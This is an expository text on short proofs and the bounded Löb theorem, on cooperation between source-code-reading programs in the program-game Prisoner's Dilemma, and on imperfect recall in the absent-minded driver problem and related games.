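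The logarithm appears because writing *k* takes a number of symbols proportional to log *k*. Critch follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem but replaces *L* with a statement *L*(*k*) that amounts to "if I have a proof of at most *g*(*k*) symbols, then *p*(*k*)". He chooses *g* to grow faster than log *k*, but slowly enough that *f*(*k*) outgrows *E*(*g*(*k*)). Steps 3 to 5 then turn a proof of *L*(*k*) with *g*(*k*) symbols into a proof of *p*(*k*) whose length is below *f*(*k*) for large *k*, so the assumption in step 1 applies. Step 7 gives one proof of *L*(*k*) for all large *k*. Filling in a particular *k* adds a multiple of log *k* symbols, which stays below *g*(*k*), so step 8 also works.

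These limits are far apart. Suppose *f*(*k*) = *k* and a proof becomes ten times longer when the system certifies it. For *k* = 2^40, log *k* is 40 and *f*(*k*) is about 1.1 trillion. Critch's formula for *g* gives about 2.1 million, and certifying a proof of that length takes 21 million symbols.

### What the bounded theorem assumes about proof checking

Critch requires that the proof system can represent every computable function, write *k* in a number of symbols proportional to log *k*, and introduce abbreviations during a proof, so that a long number has to be written out only once. The theorem allows any *E* that *f* can outgrow, but Critch thinks it reasonable to expect *E*(*n*) to be proportional to *n* in real theorem provers. If each line of a proof records which earlier lines it uses, checking the proof mostly means comparing strings.

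Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) report in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that later statements of the theorem assume this proportional cost outright. They replace the assumption with a theorem about a concrete system, Peano arithmetic with two extra constants. In this system, *E*(*n*) is bounded by a polynomial in *n* of degree 16, even without abbreviations. They checked the result in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program verifies every step of a proof. The proof of the polynomial bound takes up about 96,000 of the formalisation's 159,000 lines.

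A polynomial bound is enough because the argument certifies only proofs whose length is a power of log *k*. Raising that length to the 16th power gives a higher power of log *k*, and *k* eventually outgrows any such power. But even ignoring all other constants, (log₂ *k*)^16 stays below *k* only once *k* passes about 2^108, which is more than 10^32. Since 16 is only an upper bound on the degree, the theorem may take effect at much smaller *k*.

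### Proving that there is no short proof of a contradiction

Parikh sentences are artificial, but they are closely related to a natural sentence, Con(*m*), which states that no contradiction has a proof of at most *m* symbols in Peano arithmetic. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that proofs of Con(*m*) in Peano arithmetic need at least *m*^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than zero (reported in Freund and Pakhomov, *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, 2017).

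This bound follows from Parikh sentences. Suppose *C*ₙ had a proof shorter than *n*. Checking that proof would refute *C*ₙ, and joining the proof to the refutation would give a contradiction. If the number of steps in the check is polynomial in *n*, the whole contradiction takes at most *n*^*c* symbols for some fixed *c* and large *n*. This argument can be formalized briefly in Peano arithmetic, which gives a short proof of "if Con(*n*^*c*), then *C*ₙ". A proof of Con(*n*^*c*) with far fewer than *n* symbols would therefore lead to a proof of *C*ₙ shorter than *n*, which is impossible. Writing *m* for *n*^*c*, a proof of Con(*m*) needs roughly *m*^(1/*c*) symbols or more.

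The bound strengthens Gödel's result that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If Peano arithmetic could prove "for every *m*, Con(*m*)", then substituting a particular *m* would prove Con(*m*) with about log *m* more symbols. For large *m*, that proof would be far shorter than the *m*^ε symbols the bound requires.

The obvious way to prove Con(*m*) is to list every possible proof up to length *m*. Joosten (2006), in *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers*, puts their number at up to 2^*m*. Pudlák found that a proof of length polynomial in *m* is enough. Peano arithmetic cannot define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences of limited size. It can then show that the axioms are true and that each rule preserves truth, so no proof of this size ends in a falsehood. Duclaux and colleagues say it is an open question whether a proof of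 Con(*m*) can be as short as about *m* symbols.

With Parikh's rule, a proof of Con(*m*) needs only about log *m* symbols. We can show in Peano arithmetic that Con(*m*) is provable, because if it is true, a finite check proves it, and if it is false, Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and proves everything. The rule then lets us infer Con(*m*) itself. Con(*m*) does not refer to itself, and the proof is shorter because the rule lets us use reasoning about what is provable.

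Short proofs about a stronger system seem much harder to obtain. Pudlák conjectured that Peano arithmetic has no polynomial-length proofs of the corresponding statements about the system formed by adding "Peano arithmetic is consistent" as an axiom. Freund and Pakhomov note that proving his conjecture would also prove that P differs from NP, so it is unsurprising that the question remained open. They found that polynomial-length proofs do exist when the added axiom is a weaker statement called slow consistency, which Peano arithmetic still cannot prove. Joosten considers whether a single system could have polynomial-length proofs of this kind for every consistent system whose axioms a program can recognise quickly. He thinks this very unlikely, but proving it impossible would also settle a major open problem, by showing that NP differs from coNP.

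### Savings that a program could use

A short proof is useful to a program only if the program can find it or is given it. Searching all texts of up to 1,000 symbols is infeasible, even with an alphabet of two symbols. Duclaux and colleagues call the proof searches in their programs finite but computationally impractical, and they prove what the programs do instead of running them. A program that receives a proof from its programmer or another program only has to check it, which is much easier.

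The bounded Löb theorem is potentially useful because, once *k* is above the threshold, a proof of *p*(*k*) takes only a fixed number of symbols plus a multiple of log *k*. If *p*(*k*) describes the result of a program's own search through proofs of up to length *k*, the program can check a short proof of that result without carrying out the search. Programs that read each other's code can use such proofs to cooperate.

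Parikh's rule is also easy to build into a program. The program can act on *P* once it has a proof that *P* is provable, without needing a proof of *P* itself. This is safe if the proof system proves only truths, which the programmer has to judge. Whether the program could have its own grounds for trusting its proofs is a further problem. The rule shortens proofs most for sentences about very long proofs, and a program rarely needs such sentences unless it reasons about proof searches.

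Proof length is most likely to cause trouble when a search fails. Suppose a program looks for a proof of at most *k* symbols that it will output 0, then outputs 1 if it finds one and 0 otherwise. If the proof system proves only truths, the search fails and the program outputs 0. "This program outputs 0" is therefore a form of Parikh sentence, since it is true exactly when it has no proof within the limit. Duclaux and colleagues use a similar program to show that when a search with limit *k* fails, there may be no proof of at most *k* symbols that shows what the program does as a result.

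A larger limit often solves the problem. Suppose *P* has a short refutation, and a program needs to prove that a search for a proof of *P* up to length *k* fails. If the search found a proof, adding the refutation would give a proof of a contradiction only slightly longer than *k*. By Pudlák's result, the program can prove that no such contradiction exists with a proof whose length is polynomial in *k*. So it can prove that the search fails if its own limit is a suitable polynomial in *k*. But two programs that each need to prove the other's search has failed cannot both have the larger limit.

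## Whether self-knowledge explains cooperation between programs

A player may need its own text when the payoff depends on that text, as in program games, where programs read each other's source code before they move. In the best-known program game, two programs can cooperate even though each player would normally do better by defecting. The programs that cooperate all refer to their own text, but their opponents can also read them, so it isn't obvious whether the self-reference or the opponent's access to the code explains the cooperation.

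### The Prisoner's Dilemma as a program game

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. These are the payoffs that Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Player defects | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It gives each player 1 point, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

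Anatol Rapoport suggested in 1966 that fully rational players should cooperate anyway. Each knows that the other is in the same position and reasons equally well, so each can expect the other to make the same choice. The argument is controversial because it is hard to say what "rational" means here, or how one player's choice could bear on the other's. Howard avoids these questions by replacing the players with programs. Each program receives its opponent's source code as input and then cooperates or defects. The players now choose which programs to submit, and a pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

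### Cooperating with an exact copy

Howard's program, MIRROR, cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. A small change to the self-recognising program from earlier produces a MIRROR in one line of Python:

```
s='s=%r;print("DC"[input()==s%%s])';print("DC"[input()==s%s])
```

It prints C for a match and D for anything else. Howard's version in BASIC has 18 lines of instructions, the same 18 lines stored as data, and a final END.

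If both players submit this program, each gets 2 points. If one player submits anything else, the opponent's program defects and that player gets at most 1, so both submitting this program is a program equilibrium. The usual argument for defecting compares a player's two moves while holding the opponent's move fixed. That comparison does not apply here, because a player who switches programs also changes the opponent's move.

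Howard imagines a tournament with five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect, in which each program plays every other program once. Each copy of MIRROR gets 2 points against each of the other four copies and 1 point against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. Each defector gets 1 point in each of its nine games, for a total of 9.

R. P. McAfee had described the same program in an unpublished 1984 paper, and Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered it in 2004, when he introduced the term "program equilibrium". Howard argues that a program could compare only the subroutine each side uses for this game, so two programs with the same subroutine would cooperate even if they differed in every other respect. This is his reply to the objection that two identical programs are one player and therefore aren't playing a Prisoner's Dilemma.

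MIRROR's weakness is that it defects against every program whose text differs from its own, even another MIRROR with different spacing. Nakayama's *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* uses the recursion theorem to construct programs that recognise a wider range of programs as "kin", as long as a program can decide who counts as kin. But Nakayama proves that no such program can decide in general whether its opponent is also a kin-recogniser.

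### Why the folk theorem predicts nothing

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games, which is a result showing that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Suppose a pair of strategies, possibly randomised, gives each of two players an average payoff at least as high as it could guarantee itself against any opponent. Then some program equilibrium gives the players exactly the same average payoffs. No program equilibrium gives a player less than its guaranteed amount.

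The proof extends the idea behind MIRROR. Each program checks whether the opponent's text is the expected one. If it is, the program plays its part of the chosen pair. If not, it plays a strategy that limits the opponent to the guaranteed amount, so a player never gains by switching programs.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee itself 1 point by defecting. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give each player at least that much, and so do many unequal arrangements. Suppose one program always cooperates while the other tosses a fair coin to choose its move. The first averages 1 point and the second 2.5. If the first player switched programs, the other program would defect and the first player would get at most 1, so it has no reason to switch.

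The theorem therefore shows that programs that read each other can cooperate, but it does not predict cooperation or any other particular outcome. It also does not explain how two players who have never met would come to submit matching texts.

### Programs that look for proofs

A more flexible program can try to prove that its opponent will cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies such a program, called FairBot, and credits the idea to Vladimir Slepnev. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) limits the search to proofs of at most *k* symbols and calls the program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC cooperates if it finds a proof within the limit that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

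If the proof system proves only truths, DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent that defects. CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects if it finds a proof that the opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. It can lose to a defector, but it never defects against an opponent that cooperates.

It is hard to guess what two copies of DUPOC will do. Each cooperates only if it first proves that the other cooperates, which depends on what the other can prove about it, and so on. This looks like an endless regress that no finite proof could contain. When Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science students and faculty at several talks, about 95% expected the proof searches to fail and both programs to defect.

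Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other when their limit *k* is large enough. Let *p*(*k*) be the statement that they cooperate when their limit is *k*.

1. Suppose *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* symbols.
2. Each copy is searching for this proof, because its opponent is the other copy. So both find it and cooperate.
3. Therefore, if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* symbols, *p*(*k*) is true.
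4. The argument is the same for every *k*, so the proof system can carry it out once for all *k*.
5. By the bounded Löb theorem, *p*(*k*) is true for every *k* above some threshold.

The proof uses only the fact that a successful search leads to cooperation, so nobody has to trace one search inside another, and the regress does not arise.

The same argument applies to CUPOD with "defect" in place of "cooperate". A proof that both copies defect would make both defect, so by the same theorem they do. The copies of CUPOD get 1 point each, while the copies of DUPOC get 2, even though CUPOD seems more generous because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The results differ because the two programs require a proof for different moves, and the prediction can bring about the move that requires a proof.

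Two copies of DUPOC are also a program equilibrium. A player could score more than 2 points only by defecting while DUPOC cooperates, which never happens.

Unlike MIRROR, these programs don't need matching source code to cooperate, as Barasz and colleagues show with two FairBots written in different ways. Let *A* be "the first cooperates with the second" and *B* be "the second cooperates with the first". If *A* is provable, the second FairBot cooperates, so *B* is true. Likewise, if *B* is provable, *A* is true. So if "*A* and *B*" is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem then implies that "*A* and *B*" is provable, so both programs cooperate. This works even if the two programs are written in different programming languages and, in many cases, even if they use different proof systems.

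FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 points when it could safely have defected and got 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore introduce PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with its copies and with FairBot, and it defects against CooperateBot. For this extra proof, it needs a stronger proof system that adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

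### When DUPOC meets CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates when they play each other, but could not prove it. The programs are mirror images, which suggests they would make opposite moves, but the proof system may not treat the two moves alike. If it codes cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, a statement about defecting might need a slightly longer proof than the same statement about cooperating, and a proof search might fail for that reason alone.

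Duclaux and colleagues settle the question for a proof system they designed to be symmetrical. The system adds to Peano arithmetic one constant for each move. It also adds an axiom that one of these constants is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two constants throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. So if we swap "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in two programs, each program's proof search succeeds or fails as before, and each program makes the opposite move.

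This exchange turns DUPOC into CUPOD and CUPOD into DUPOC. The same two programs are playing each other, so CUPOD's move must be the opposite of DUPOC's. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CUPOD cooperates. DUPOC gets 3 points and CUPOD gets 0. Neither program finds the proof it searches for. The result holds for every limit *k*, but it depends on the symmetry of this system.

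The same work corrects a claim by Critch and colleagues that a program called DIMCID would cooperate with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". If DIMCID provably defects, that statement is provable too, because its first part is provably false. DIMCID would then find the proof and defect. By Löb's theorem, it therefore defects against every opponent for large enough *k*. The proof is spurious, like the one that makes a program take 5 dollars instead of 10.

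Duclaux and colleagues used Lean to check the outcomes for a library of twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program against its own copy. Lean verified a definite outcome for 69 pairs. The other nine depend on the open question of whether Con(*n*), the consistency statement discussed earlier, has a proof of about *n* symbols. For these, Lean verified what would follow from each answer.

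One of the nine involves a program that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. When it plays DUPOC, it searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD, fails to find one, and cooperates. To cooperate too, DUPOC has to prove within the same limit that this search fails. If a short enough proof exists, both cooperate. Otherwise DUPOC defects and gets 3 points. A version of PrudentBot with a length limit, which is not among the twelve, has the same problem against a copy of itself. Barasz and colleagues could use a stronger proof system for such claims, but the only option for a program with a length limit is a larger limit.

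### Running the opponent's program

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running the opponent's code. If both programs do this, each simulation starts another one and neither program ever moves. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a remedy that Oesterheld proposed in 2019. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program with its own source code as input and copies the resulting move.

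When two such programs meet, each level of simulation ends the chain with probability ε. With ε = 0.1, the chain lasts ten levels on average. The last level always cooperates, and every level above it copies that move, so both programs cooperate.

A program that always defects benefits from the random cooperation. With Howard's payoffs, it gets 3 points with probability ε and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. This is no more than the 2 points for cooperating as long as ε is at most one half, so two of the randomly cooperating programs are then in equilibrium.

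The simulating program also cooperates with DUPOC. If it is provable that the simulating program cooperates, DUPOC cooperates, and then the simulating program does too, either by chance or by copying DUPOC. So if the simulating program's cooperation is provable, it happens, and Löb's theorem applies again. Oesterheld concludes that programs with quite different methods can cooperate without any agreement between their programmers. When one of these programs plays MIRROR, neither side cooperates.

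### Payor's lemma

The usual proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to its own provability. Critch and colleagues asked whether the theorem has a proof without such a sentence. A simpler result, named after James Payor, doesn't need one and is enough for some programs to cooperate. As before, □*X* stands for "*X* is provable":

If Peano arithmetic proves □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then it proves *x*.

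The proof relies only on the facts that Peano arithmetic can confirm its own proofs and can join them together.

1. "*x* → (□*x* → *x*)" is true by logic alone, so □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*).
2. Together with the assumption, this gives □*x* → *x*.
3. Since □*x* → *x* now has a proof, □(□*x* → *x*) is true and provable.
4. The assumption then gives *x*.

Let *x* be "everyone in this group cooperates", and suppose each program in the group cooperates when it can prove "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true". The programs' design then satisfies the lemma's assumption, so they all cooperate. The proof contains no self-referential sentence, but the programs are still self-referential because *x* is a statement about what they do.

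### The program's own text and its reader

All these programs use their own text. MIRROR compares it with the opponent's, DUPOC tries to determine what the opponent does when given it, and the simulating program gives it to the opponent as input. The programs don't have to be given this text. Howard and Nakayama give a program only the opponent's source code, and their programs reconstruct their own. Oesterheld gives programs direct access to their own text for convenience but notes that a quine would give the same results.

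A twin that stores DUPOC's text as a constant makes the same moves as DUPOC but can score lower. The twin searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with DUPOC, not with the twin itself, and the opponent can tell the two apart. If an opponent cooperates only with the exact text of DUPOC, both programs cooperate with it, but DUPOC gets 2 points and the twin gets 0 because the opponent defects against it. This is a counterexample to the deflationary view that the twin would do just as well because it makes the same moves.

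TitForTatBot, from the library of Duclaux and colleagues, is a similar case. It makes the move that its opponent makes against CooperateBot, so it does not need its own source code. Two copies cooperate. However, OBot, another program in the library, cooperates with CooperateBot but defects against TitForTatBot. TitForTatBot therefore cooperates with OBot and gets the lowest payoff. To protect itself, a program has to determine how its opponent plays against it, rather than against CooperateBot.

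A program may not need the complete text of its source code to recognize an exact copy of itself. Duclaux and colleagues mention games, studied by Oesterheld and others in 2023, in which each program sees only a number that measures how similar it is to its opponent. If the number shows whether the two texts are identical, a program can limit its cooperation to exact copies without having either text, because the comparison that MIRROR makes for itself is built into the rules of the game.

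Cooperation also doesn't require a program to recognise a copy of itself. Howard points out that one could write two programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other but defect against their own copies. For example, each could contain a label, rebuild its own text with the other program's label in place of its own, and cooperate if the result matches the opponent's text. P uses its own text here only to work out what Q's text should be.

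A program's access to its own source code does not help sustain cooperation if the opponent's program cannot read that code. Suppose neither program can read the other. A player who replaces MIRROR with a program that always defects earns one point more, because the opponent's move stays the same. Cooperation therefore cannot be an equilibrium, however much information the programs have about themselves.

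Duclaux and colleagues prove a more general result that also covers partial reading. In their terms, a player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that makes any move it wants and looks the same to the opponent. In an equilibrium, such a player must be making its best reply to the opponent's move, since otherwise it could switch to a better move without the opponent reacting. If both players have undetectable deviations, the possible outcomes of equilibria without randomisation are exactly those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect in any such equilibrium even if only one has undetectable deviations. That player defects, and the other does too because defecting gives it 1 point instead of 0.

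Self-knowledge only partly explains cooperation between programs. A player benefits from cooperating because switching to a defecting program would change what the opponent does, and the opponent can respond this way only if it reads the player's program. Access to its own text lets a program respond to how the opponent treats it in particular. Without that access, a program like DUPOC's twin can cooperate with the wrong opponents.

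### Experiments with partly readable programs

Duclaux and colleagues also varied how much programs can learn about each other. They used eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, CooperateBot, DefectBot, TitForTatBot and OBot. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator loses 1.

They first studied the case where programs can read each other completely, and looked for all the equilibria in which players choose, possibly at random, from these eight. The equilibria fall into three groups, in which the probability of mutual cooperation is 1, 11/18 or 0, so equilibrium alone does not determine the outcome even in this small library. To see which equilibria a population would reach, they simulated 1,000 populations. Each started with a random mixture of programs, and a program's share grew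 when it earned more than the average. All 1,000 reached full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one.

This result depends somewhat on the choice of programs. When the library also included one program that cooperates with every program except DUPOC and another that cooperates with every program except CUPOD, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. The main results also assume that the short proofs do not exist, which is an open question. If they do exist, 95.9% of populations with the original eight programs reach full cooperation.

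For partial reading, each program receives the probability that it is facing each of the eight programs. It works out how it would act against each one, and cooperates if those it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α. A higher α makes a program more cautious. At α = 0.8, it has to be at least 80% sure that it faces an opponent it would cooperate with.

The probabilities depend on the actual opponent, and programs that resemble it get more weight. The experiment used two measures of resemblance. The behavioural measure counts the opponents against which two programs make different moves, and the syntactic measure compares the structure of their source code. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent that this information removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits, so a transparency of one third corresponds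 to one bit. The researchers tested every level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. These are the lowest levels at which full cooperation was an equilibrium under the behavioural measure:

| Caution α | Lowest transparency for full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. At α = 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection when transparency is 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency where they cycled without settling. The syntactic measure gave the same pattern, with a lower threshold of 0.07 at α = 0.5. At α = 1, the threshold under both measures is complete transparency, because at any lower level a program still assigns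 some probability to facing DefectBot.

The experiment gives direct evidence about what self-knowledge contributes, because the programs can refer to themselves in the same way at every level of transparency. At each level, DUPOC searches for proofs of how each possible opponent would act if that opponent knew for certain that it was facing DUPOC. Only the information that programs receive about each other changes, and that is enough to turn universal defection into universal cooperation.

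The exact thresholds apply only to these eight programs and this rule for handling uncertainty. If the short consistency proofs do exist, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but no longer through a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues have not proved that greater transparency favours cooperation in general. Greater transparency lets programs detect more defectors, but it also changes the information every program acts on, so an equilibrium at one level of transparency may disappear at a higher one.

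## Whether knowing one's strategy can replace memory

A player that has forgotten an earlier move can sometimes work it out from its strategy. Suppose a player chooses left or right, forgets the choice, and then chooses again. If it knows that its strategy is to go right both times, it can infer that it went right the first time. Knowing its strategy helps less when the player has also lost track of how many moves it has made.

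### The absent-minded driver

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, the economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man in a bar planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 points. The second leads home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he reaches a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that at either one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

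He cannot plan to pass the first exit and leave at the second, because any plan for one exit also applies to the other. If he always leaves, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. He does better by tossing a coin at each exit, which averages 1.25 points. In general, if he continues with probability *p* at each exit, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*². So

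average payoff = 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now suppose he follows this plan and comes to an exit. Over many such trips he reaches the second exit two thirds as often as the first, so he gives probability 3/5 to being at the first. He considers continuing with some new probability *p*, both here and at any later exit. The value of doing so is

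3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4(1 − *p*) + *p*) = 1.6 + 1.2*p* − 1.8*p*²

Keeping *p* at 2/3 is worth 1.6 points, but changing it to 1/3 is worth 1.8. So he seems to have a reason to revise the plan, even though his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an exit. If he had continued with probability 1/3 from the start, he would have averaged only 1 point. The only probability he would not want to revise this way is 4/9, which averages about 1.19 points.

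The driver's estimate of where he is depends on knowing his own plan. If he planned to leave at every exit, he would know that any exit he reached was the first. If he planned to continue at every exit, he would think the two exits equally likely and expect 2 points from leaving now. Piccione and Rubinstein observe that this reasoning is circular. If he leaves whenever he reaches an exit, he must be at the first one, where he should continue.

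### What the driver can change at an exit

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the driver has different things to consider at the bar and at an exit, but deny that there is any inconsistency. On their view, he can decide at an exit only what to do there. The same reasoning will apply at the other exit, but he can't control his action at a place where he isn't. He should therefore assume that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, and compare his two present moves:

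leaving = 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

continuing = 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

The moves are worth the same, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein give this calculation too and prove that in any such problem the best plan passes the test. But bad plans can also pass. Suppose the player who forgets its first choice gets 2 points for going right twice, 1 for going left twice and 0 otherwise. A player whose plan is to go left twice would get 0 instead of 1 by changing either move alone.

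Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, finds an exception to the general result when a player's information doesn't sort its decision points into separate groups. For instance, a driver might recognise the first exit but, at the second, be unsure which exit he has reached. In some problems of this kind, the best plan made in advance fails the test during play.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) ask why the driver should treat a change of action as a single event that gives him no evidence about what he will do at the next exit, where his circumstances will be identical. They also imagine a program that computes the driver's probability at each exit. He can then either carry out the result or replace the program with one that always continues with some other fixed probability. If the program computes 2/3 and the replacement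 would use 1/3, the earlier calculation favours the replacement by 1.8 to 1.6. Replacing the program does give the driver control over the later exit, because the new program will run there.

The calculation still assumes that the driver kept the old program at any exit he has already passed. But a driver who always accepts the replacement accepts it at the first exit and averages 1 point. The reply by Aumann and colleagues therefore works for a driver who chooses one move at a time, but a driver who can replace his program must also consider whether he would already have replaced it at an earlier exit.

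The plan also seems to gain value during the trip. It is worth 4/3 at the bar but 8/5 at an exit, even if the driver changes nothing. The value rises because he counts exits instead of trips, so a trip that reaches both exits counts twice. If he counts each trip once and divides its probability equally between the exits it reaches, he gives probability 2/3 to being at the first exit, and the plan is worth 4/3 in both places. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) calls the first method generalized thirding and the second generalized double halving.

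Counting trips can lead to losing bets, however. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the road has one exit or two, and the driver always continues. If he counts trips, he thinks at each exit that the two roads are equally likely, so he accepts a bet that wins $1.10 on the one-exit road and loses $1 on the other. Half the time he wins $1.10, but the other half he passes two exits, takes the bet at each, and loses $2.

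### Switching strategies as a form of memory

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern argued in 1997 that such puzzles depend on what the player knows about the strategy it is using. Halpern and Moses explain his point in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs* with another game from Piccione and Rubinstein. Nature moves left or right with equal probability. The player sees the move and can either stop and get 2 points or continue. If it continues, it forgets nature's move and has to guess it.

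| Nature's move | Stop | Continue and guess left | Continue and guess right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| Right | 2 | −2 | 4 |

A player following a fixed strategy has to make the same guess in both cases. The best strategy, *f*, is to stop after left, continue after right and guess right, for an average of 3 points. But once nature has moved left, the player can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by switching to *f*′, which is to continue after left, stop after right and guess left. Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that the player should want to switch.

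Halpern agrees, provided that the player always knows which strategy it is using. Otherwise, a player that had switched might later go back to *f*, guess "right" and lose 6 points. A player that knows its strategy can work out what nature did. If it has to guess while using *f*, nature moved right, because *f* stops after left, and if it is using *f*′, nature moved left. The player can therefore guess differently at two points that it was supposed to be unable to tell apart. It averages 3.5 points, as much as a player with perfect memory could get.

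Game theorists use an information set to group decision points that a player can't tell apart, and a strategy has to prescribe the same move at each of them. Halpern's example shows that the situations a player can't distinguish may not match these sets. He proposes describing the player's information separately, with a local state that can include the strategy the player is using. The player's move then depends on this state.

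Knowing a fixed strategy does not increase the payoff in this game. A player that always uses *f* can also infer, when it guesses, that nature moved right, but *f* already makes it guess right. The extra half point comes from switching between *f* and *f*′, because the strategy in use then records nature's move. The absent-minded driver could likewise start with the strategy "continue" and replace it with "leave" as he passes an exit. If he always knew which strategy he was using, he would get home every time. But a strategy that he can rewrite and consult works like a notebook, and Piccione and Rubinstein rule out external aids to memory. A program that can read but not change its source code has no such aid, because it finds the same text at both exits.

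Whether a player can keep a new strategy after forgetting why it adopted it depends on the situation. The economist Pierpaolo Battigalli thinks that a player in the guessing game cannot tell its later self to depart from the original plan, because the later self cannot observe that anything has changed. Piccione and Rubinstein answer that an officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to tell them whether to fire. Similarly, someone may forget a detailed report but remember what they decided after reading it.

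Halpern later returned to the difference between committing to a strategy before play and reconsidering it during play. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014), Halpern and Pass study players who lose utility by computing and may therefore choose to forget. Committing and reconsidering can give different results in ordinary games with forgetful players, but Halpern and Pass show that under natural assumptions they give the same results when computation reduces players' utility.

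### Knowing that a strategy wins and knowing which one

Logicians have developed formal languages for stating what players can achieve and what they know. In these languages, the order of "knows" and "there is a strategy" affects a statement's meaning.

Suppose a prize is behind one of two closed doors, and a player who can't see it may open one door. If the prize is on the left, "open the left door" wins, and if it is on the right, "open the right door" wins. The player therefore knows that some strategy wins, but there is no strategy that she knows to be a winning one. Writing K for "the player knows that", the difference is between

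K(there is a strategy that wins)

and

there is a strategy such that K(it wins).

Only the upper statement is true of this player. For the lower one to be true, a single strategy would have to win in every situation she considers possible.

If the player watches someone place the prize behind the left door, both statements become true. If she then forgets what she saw, only the first remains true, unless she has adopted the strategy "open the left door" and still knows that she chose it because it wins. She can then infer where the prize is, as Halpern's player can infer what nature did.

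### Players who do not know their own strategy

In most of these languages, a player knows a statement if it is true in every history that she can't distinguish from the actual one, where a history is a sequence of positions that the game has passed through. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information* (Maubert and Murano, 2018) compares two versions of this definition. The informed semantics counts only histories in which the players have followed their actual strategies, so each player in effect knows everyone's strategy. The uninformed semantics also counts histories in which the players have not followed those strategies.

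Under the uninformed semantics, a player does not even know her own strategy. Suppose she can press either of two buttons, each of which turns on a different lamp in another room. Her strategy is to press the left button, and she does. Her observations include the positions she has seen but not her own moves, so the history in which she pressed the right button looks the same to her, and she does not know which lamp is on. Maubert and Murano think this semantics can suit an agent that receives its strategy one step at a time and can't find out what it would have done in other circumstances, though it seems odd for a person.

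The player could learn which lamp is on either by knowing her strategy or by remembering which button she pressed. The logician Bernd Puchala observed in 2010 that these come to the same thing if the player has synchronous perfect recall, meaning that she remembers everything she has observed and knows how many steps have passed. If she knows her strategy, she can apply it to her past observations and recover each of her moves. The other direction takes a short argument:

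1. Suppose she remembers her own moves. Take any history that she can't distinguish from the actual one.
2. At each step, the two histories have looked the same to her so far, so her strategy prescribes the same move in both.
3. She made that move in the actual history. Her moves are the same in both histories, so she made it in the other one too.
4. The other history therefore also follows her strategy.

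So if she remembers her moves, also knowing her strategy does not let her rule out any further histories.

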